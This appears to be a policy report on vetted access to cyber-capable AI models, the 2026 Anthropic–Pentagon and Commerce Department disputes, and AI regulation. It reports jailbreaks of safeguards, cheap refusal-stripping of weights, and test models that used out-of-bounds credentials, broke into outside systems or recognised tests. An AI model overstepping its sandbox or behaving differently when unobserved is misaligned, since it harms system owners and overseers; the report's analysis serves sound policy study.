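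A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went at first only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. This lets the company sell a model for ordinary work while limiting the most dangerous uses to people it has vetted.

Its success depends on how precisely Fable's classifiers can pick out dangerous uses. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, more precise classifiers let more defenders do their work without applying for vetted access.

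In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program and opened Mythos 5.1 to many more applicants. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, describes three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individual researchers may apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as watching for intrusions, responding to them and analysing malware. Red Team Access covers staged attacks and is only for organisations. All three tiers include Mythos, and each higher tier blocks less but requires more identity checks and tighter security.

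Members must let Anthropic retain their data, so the company has a record to examine if it suspects misuse. It can then close the account, as it can for users of any model it hosts. By 15 December, Defense Access members must also switch to a phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys.

The two companies' most permissive models differ in how much refusal training their weights retain. Mythos has the same weights as Fable, so a thief who stole them would get a model with the same refusal training. OpenAI trained most of the refusals out of GPT-5.6-Cyber. This helps specialists whom those refusals would otherwise stop, but it creates another set of weights that needs especially strong protection from theft.

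### How many get in, and what they achieve

OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June. The figures are hard to compare because OpenAI counts people and Anthropic counts organisations, some of them very large. Anthropic's figure also predates its October expansion.

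The companies justified their numbers differently. OpenAI wants to get its models to defenders everywhere before attackers use AI at scale, and accepts that reduced safeguards bring extra risk. Anthropic began with the software whose failure would do the most damage. In June, it said that it lacked safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. But it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities, and it has since admitted a broader range of participants. In October, Interact Software, which makes company intranets, received Defense Access.

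In both arguments, trusted access is a head start, so when each defender gets access matters. The largest software companies got Mythos in April, and the second group got it in June. At the lag that the UK AI Security Institute measured, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos by November, so a small firm admitted in October would have a month or two at most. K3's results in July suggest that the real lag may be longer.

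Defenders have found many flaws. Some members of Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says used to take a larger team several months. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

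These figures are weak evidence of how much safer anyone is. The members counted their own findings, and Anthropic has not published how severe the 129,000 flaws are or what share of them have been fixed. An attacker with a similar model could still exploit an unfixed flaw. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, and it now offers infrastructure operators on-site engineers as well as models. The slow steps are checking reports and installing repairs, which still require people who know the system.

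Some defenders could probably find the same flaws with an open-weight model. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. That is second-hand evidence from a seller, though it is consistent with the official tests, in which the best closed models were well ahead of K3. Trusted access is most valuable for flaws that only the best models can find, and the case for careful vetting is also strongest for those flaws.

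### Where vetting can fail

Criminals have already used a stolen API key to attack other organisations, and a vetted account would be more useful to them. Physical security keys stop a thief who has only a password, and Anthropic is ending API keys in Defense Access, presumably because a copied key works without a login. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls a vetted user's computer, since the requests then come from the user's own machine after a genuine login.

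A skilled thief could probably get much more out of a stolen Blue account by jailbreaking Sol than by making plain requests. Sol completed only 2% of the advanced requests, which seem to have been plain, but it complied far more often in OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

Vetting errors can also let the wrong people in. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected Blue users' access and told them to verify their identity again. Its notice doesn't include the cause or the number of accounts affected. Some of those users had presumably gained access without a proper identity check, since OpenAI required a new one.

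When the customer is an organisation, the developer also has to trust that organisation's staff and contractors. The unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's access. The breach of this restricted release is confirmed, but it doesn't prove that the group attacked anyone. OpenAI's help pages explain how users lose access but don't give the number who have lost it for misuse. Without such figures, the public can't tell whether abuse is rare or rarely detected.

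OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to resell or share access, but it lets approved firms in a separate partner programme, such as Accenture, IBM, PwC and CrowdStrike, build its cyber models into the services they sell. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme. A product with one fixed function is harder to misuse than an open-ended conversation, so this seems a sensible way to reach small firms with no security specialists. However, an attacker could still use it to find flaws in somebody else's published code.

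Vetting also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-bounds service alone in 99.93% of OpenAI's tests, even without special safety instructions. That 0.07% failure rate would still mean about seven incidents in 10,000 similar tasks. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so it may behave worse on real systems.

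### Who counts as a defender?

Independent researchers and small firms are in the weakest position. Individuals cannot normally get Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, even if they test systems for a living. Security researchers have complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. The companies have a reason to prefer organisations, which have more to lose from a breach of contract and can supervise their staff. But excluding individuals also favours a careless large firm over a careful independent researcher.

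Access also depends on nationality and place. Daybreak is not available in every region. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times's partial list of countries in the June expansion. The 14 countries listed are friendly to the United States and mostly in Europe, and none are in Africa or Latin America. At first, only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Users everywhere benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs shared software, but a hospital in an excluded country can't use the same model to check its own network. The hospital may well choose a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did, and CNA reports fears that American restrictions will drive customers to Chinese companies.

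The developers make these choices largely in private. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an impostor could use a list of the checks to prepare a false application, and naming the organisations with access might make them targets. But both companies also sell security products, so they may be deciding whether a competitor gets the best tools. An outside body could hear appeals without publishing the checks, and the companies could report how many applicants they reject, by country and size of firm. A government can also interfere with these decisions, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

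### Why biology is different

Anthropic vets biologists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Its biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version, compared with 60% for security. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that answers blocked security requests.

Developers also find it harder to establish what an applicant is entitled to do in biology than in cybersecurity. A security firm can show that it owns a network or has the owner's permission to test it. No owner can give a biologist permission to study a dangerous virus, so the developer has to judge the researcher, the laboratory and the purpose of the work.

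Withdrawing access also achieves less in biology, because a biologist keeps any instructions the model has already given, while a hacker cut off halfway through an attack loses the system that was carrying it out. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that such instructions are of limited use to beginners, but vetting for expertise selects the people who could do the most with them.

Defenders also benefit more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity, because a software company can distribute a fix within weeks while a new vaccine takes much longer to test and produce. These differences favour narrower permissions in biology. A developer could, for example, unblock work on one family of viruses for one laboratory and leave its other biology safeguards on.

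## Can a government order safeguards lifted, or a model withdrawn?

In 2026 the US government clashed with Anthropic twice over the limits on its models. The Department of Defense wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude and punished the company for refusing. The Commerce Department, acting on a report that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users.

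### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of the first dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. By January 2026 the Claude Gov usage policy allowed some things that the public policy forbids, such as offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

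The department accepted these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

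Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar the department and its partners from working with it. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that it endangers national security, while invoking the act implies that it is essential.

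Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before designated an American company this way.

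Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The government penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits but never legally ordered it to lift them, so neither court had to decide whether such an order would be valid.

### Contract terms and trained refusals

The two disputed limits were contract terms, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't read the requests, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. An ordinary customer who breaks Anthropic's rules may lose their account, but Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken them.

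Trained refusals, by contrast, operate whether or not anyone is watching, and a new contract doesn't remove them. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it would have to train and deliver a replacement. An official who wants "safeguards lifted" could therefore be asking a company to sign an amended contract or to build a different model, which is a much larger demand.

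The Pentagon asked for the amended contract in the negotiations, but it also had complaints about Claude's refusals. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble in 2025 because it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

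Agreeing to all lawful uses would not by itself have made Claude Gov an unsafeguarded model, because its trained refusals would have stayed in place. The contract also did not guarantee that the model would refuse a forbidden task. Only testing can show whether Claude Gov would, for example, sort through the private messages of a million Americans. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, but Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests.

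### The argument over who decides

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the more practical argument that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether an essential tool will work.

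Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, a requirement that would worry commanders. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with another contractor, how the military had used Claude in an operation. This second example is weak because Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

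Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. This is like a manufacturer warning that its product is unfit for a particular use, and the objection would weaken if the models became reliable enough. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

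The surveillance argument is harder for a company to make, because it means arguing that the law permits too much. In a democracy, correcting the law is the legislature's job, and voters can't remove Amodei if he is wrong. But the right to decide on lawful use doesn't include a right to buy from a particular company on any terms. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

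A single company's refusal also has limited effect. Anthropic's limits could keep only Claude out of autonomous weapons, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designations rested on different laws. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin suspended that designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August.

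Lin read the law as directed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and found that openly insisting on contract terms was not such an act. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin found no evidence for this. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond.

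The government's own conduct counted against it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Agencies later discussed using Mythos, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under this law while the case was pending. It was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court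 upheld the designation two to one.

The majority's reasoning matters well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because it concerned a narrower law.

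Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited Claude's past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its terms. PJ Media reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

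The dispute was about a contract, but on the majority's reading, almost every AI developer manipulates its models, because almost every developer trains them to refuse something. The department must still find a significant national security risk and conclude that no milder measure would be enough, but the court showed that it will defer heavily to the department on both. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies can't promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation.

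The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. It doesn't require Anthropic to change a model, and it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. The commercial pressure is still heavy, and a smaller company might well give in to it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

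On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the broader law stands, so Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work despite having won in one court.

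### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The order was unrelated to the military's use of Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

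The reported reason was a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's limits on hacking tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The order also covered Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted users. A jailbreak of Fable hardly explains this, since Mythos users already had permission to do more. The officials may have been worried about foreign access to the underlying capability through either product.

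Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, while older ones such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. To block only foreigners, it would have needed to know the nationality of every person using the models. Location would not have told it this, because the order covered a French engineer in Ohio but not an American in Paris. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and one business account may serve thousands of employees or an automated agent acting for several people. Anthropic apparently had no quick way to tell which users were American, so Americans lost access too, including those using Mythos to defend networks.

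In late June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable would return worldwide the next day. In a letter quoted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

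These are promises about future conduct, and none specifically mentions the jailbreak. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the administration neither explained its decision nor described any changes that had made the model safe. The public therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the fault or officials decided it had never been serious.

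### Uncertain powers and no settled test

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

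This order was far broader, applying to every foreigner in the world and to models that no export control had covered before. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. The power the department likely used also fits the reported problem awkwardly, because the letters are for weapons of mass destruction and the jailbreak concerned hacking. The department may have linked the two, or relied on another part of the law. Outsiders can't check without the text, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days with these questions unanswered.

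Sexton's main criticism is that no systematic evaluation had shown Fable to be more dangerous than its competitors. Another company found the jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The Wall Street Journal article that Sexton cites attributes the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Amazon both hosts Claude and competes with it, so it may have been well informed, but it also had a stake in the outcome. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received no such order, though the comparison he cites covers coding, not hacking.

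A government can reasonably defend acting before the tests are complete. If a model is helping attackers, they can keep using it during the evaluation, and the government can restore access to a closed model if the concern proves unfounded. But this justifies only a short emergency order, and officials still need a standard for ending it. That standard can't be whether a jailbreak exists, because testers have found jailbreaks for all the leading models. Officials could have graded this jailbreak by severity, as Anthropic does, but if they did, they didn't publish the result.

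The secrecy also encouraged suspicion. Just Security notes that some people saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Nothing published proves this, but the government gave the public no evidence to rule it out.

Ten days after an executive order set up voluntary government access to new models, the Commerce Department showed that it could also use compulsion. But a formal order isn't always necessary. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "optimal". European politicians described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own models.

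### What a government can't reach

Commerce could remove Fable worldwide by contacting one company, because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but existing copies would have kept working. Downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would also keep working, whatever Washington or Beijing ordered. Governments can still make an open-weight model less convenient to get by pressuring hosting sites and inference providers in their own countries.

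Open weights would also have changed the Pentagon dispute. A military that has the weights doesn't need the developer to remove the refusals, because its own engineers can do it at the modest costs described earlier. This might breach a licence, but the developer probably wouldn't notice. The Pentagon had to bargain with Anthropic because it wanted a closed model, whose capabilities Hegseth called "exquisite". When a model is closed, a government can compel the developer to protect the public, and the developer can refuse a government's demand for fewer limits, but publishing the weights removes both of these checks.

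Claude Gov falls between the two. Anthropic could not switch off the copy on the department's systems, but it could decline to supply the next version. As long as new models are much better than the previous year's, that gives the company some bargaining power, even over a customer whose use it cannot monitor or stop.

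## What does the law already require?

The US government acted against Anthropic under laws on exports and military purchasing. Laws written for AI models are newer, and they mostly regulate the company that trained the model. Ordinary criminal law applies to people who use a model to commit a crime. Few rules apply to those who are neither the developer nor the criminal user, such as a person who removes a model's safeguards and reposts it, or a company that sells access to the modified model.

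### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and placed it on the European market. Which rules apply depends partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm that affects the whole European market.

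Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce those risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

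A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence is exempt from producing the technical documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. However, the duty to keep the weights secure has little effect after publication, because anyone can copy them.

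The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and tell a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

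These duties also apply to foreign developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a company releases a model outside the EU and somebody later builds it into a product for the European market, the original developer is the provider unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If it has, the company that brought the model to Europe is the provider.

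A person or firm that modifies someone else's model (a downstream modifier) can also become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, as described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this happens if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it does if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

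Even when a modification exceeds the threshold, the modifier has duties only for that modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### How far stripping falls below the threshold

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The *Badllama 3* researchers removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, on one processor. If that processor did 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is generous for the hardware of 2024, the job took

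2,700 × 10¹⁵ = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is less than a millionth of the threshold for models with systemic risk and about 1/12,000 of the lower fallback figure.

Retraining a larger model would also fall well below the threshold. LMSYS's harmless retraining of Kimi K3 took 12 hours. On 64 accelerators at the same speed, that comes to about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a 1,200th of the threshold. Forty such runs would use about a thirtieth of it, or a third if the chips were ten times as fast. Refusal ablation uses no training compute.

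Crossing the threshold would take over 900,000 hours on one accelerator, even at full speed. At the 2024 price of about $3.30 an hour, that would cost roughly $3 million, compared with a few dollars for the *Badllama 3* run.

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much capability a modifier has added, because new capabilities usually take a lot of training, but a poor guide to how much protection they have removed. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, 51 examples were enough to undo most refusals.

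A regulator could argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk, however little compute it took. CMS and Orrick both describe the one-third figure as only indicative, which leaves room for that argument. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the specific case it gives is exceeding the one-third threshold. A hobbyist who relied on that answer would have a good defence.

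### Three American states

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. Of three similar state laws, it is the only one in force as of December 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main Illinois duties start a year later.

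California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that trains such a model, and a "large" one also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. In California and New York, the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Someone who downloads a finished model and removes its safeguards uses almost none, so they would not qualify. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, apparently with the same result.

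| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
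| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

**Safety plans.** A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what protections it applies and how it uses outside testers. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Both let the company choose its own standards, and neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep a model closed or a refusal rate it must reach.

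The definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of the harm an unsafeguarded model could do. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a gang closely directed an unsafeguarded model through a cyberattack that did over $1 billion in damage, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because people supervised it.

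The three acts also exclude information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a book or website. This is a marginal-risk test with a stricter baseline than the one OpenAI and Thinking Machines used, because a developer can't exclude information just because a rival's model would provide it.

**Security of weights.** The plan must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against theft or alteration by outsiders or its own staff. None of the acts sets a minimum, such as one of RAND's security levels, so a company that promised only weak protection would comply by providing it. The duty ends once the developer publishes the weights, because it covers only unreleased ones.

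Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A secret theft by a foreign state would not meet that condition, and neither would a leak that has not hurt anyone yet. The statute's separate chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that includes damage to property.

**Internal use.** Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule, which the developer can set itself in California but which the responsible office must agree to in New York. The summaries stay confidential. These duties presumably apply to a helpful-only version, since it can also be a frontier model, but no act mentions models with their safeguards removed or limits who in the company may use them. Giving a model to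 outside evaluators for testing doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can do this without first publishing a report on that version.

California's reporting duty is narrow. On the published facts, it probably didn't cover the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. However, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders rather than deceiving its developer.

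**Audits.** Only Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm each year to check its compliance. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid based on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The auditor also assesses internal controls, but it mainly checks whether the developer followed the act and its own plan, so a developer that followed a bad plan could still pass.

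The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but under all three acts only large developers face these fines. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits under their acts, though victims can still sue under other laws.

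California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the Pentagon obtained a model that does not refuse requests and used it lawfully, the state would have little power to object.

### Federal policy

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), the order sets up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release. The purpose is to study the models' advanced hacking abilities.

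UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause under which this part of the order can't be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement". The clause covers publication and distribution as well as development, so a company can publish weights without showing them to the government first. It doesn't cancel powers under other laws, such as export controls.

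The scheme may build on existing tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that major developers had already agreed to let the centre evaluate models before release for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Those agreements are also voluntary.

In September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. No court can enforce the accord, and it doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it.

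### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates the service more than the model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer such services to the public in China. Providers must prevent and remove illegal content and act against users who break the law. If the service can influence public opinion, the provider also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Moonshot therefore has these duties for its chat service in China, while somebody who runs K3's weights privately abroad does not.

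The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, and developers give its AI Security Institute access by agreement. However, an older law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, makes it a crime to supply a program or data intending that it be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. Model weights are data, so a person who advertised a model with its safeguards removed to hackers might well commit this offence. It would be much harder to prove the necessary belief against someone who posted a general-purpose model with many lawful uses.

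### Sexual images

For most dangers, lawmakers have regulated developers or punished harmful acts. Some have also banned tools for making sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI systems for making both kinds of image. The National Law Review reported in July that the bans apply from 2 December 2026. The act prohibits placing such a system on the market as well as using it, so a seller can break the law even if no customer has made an image with it.

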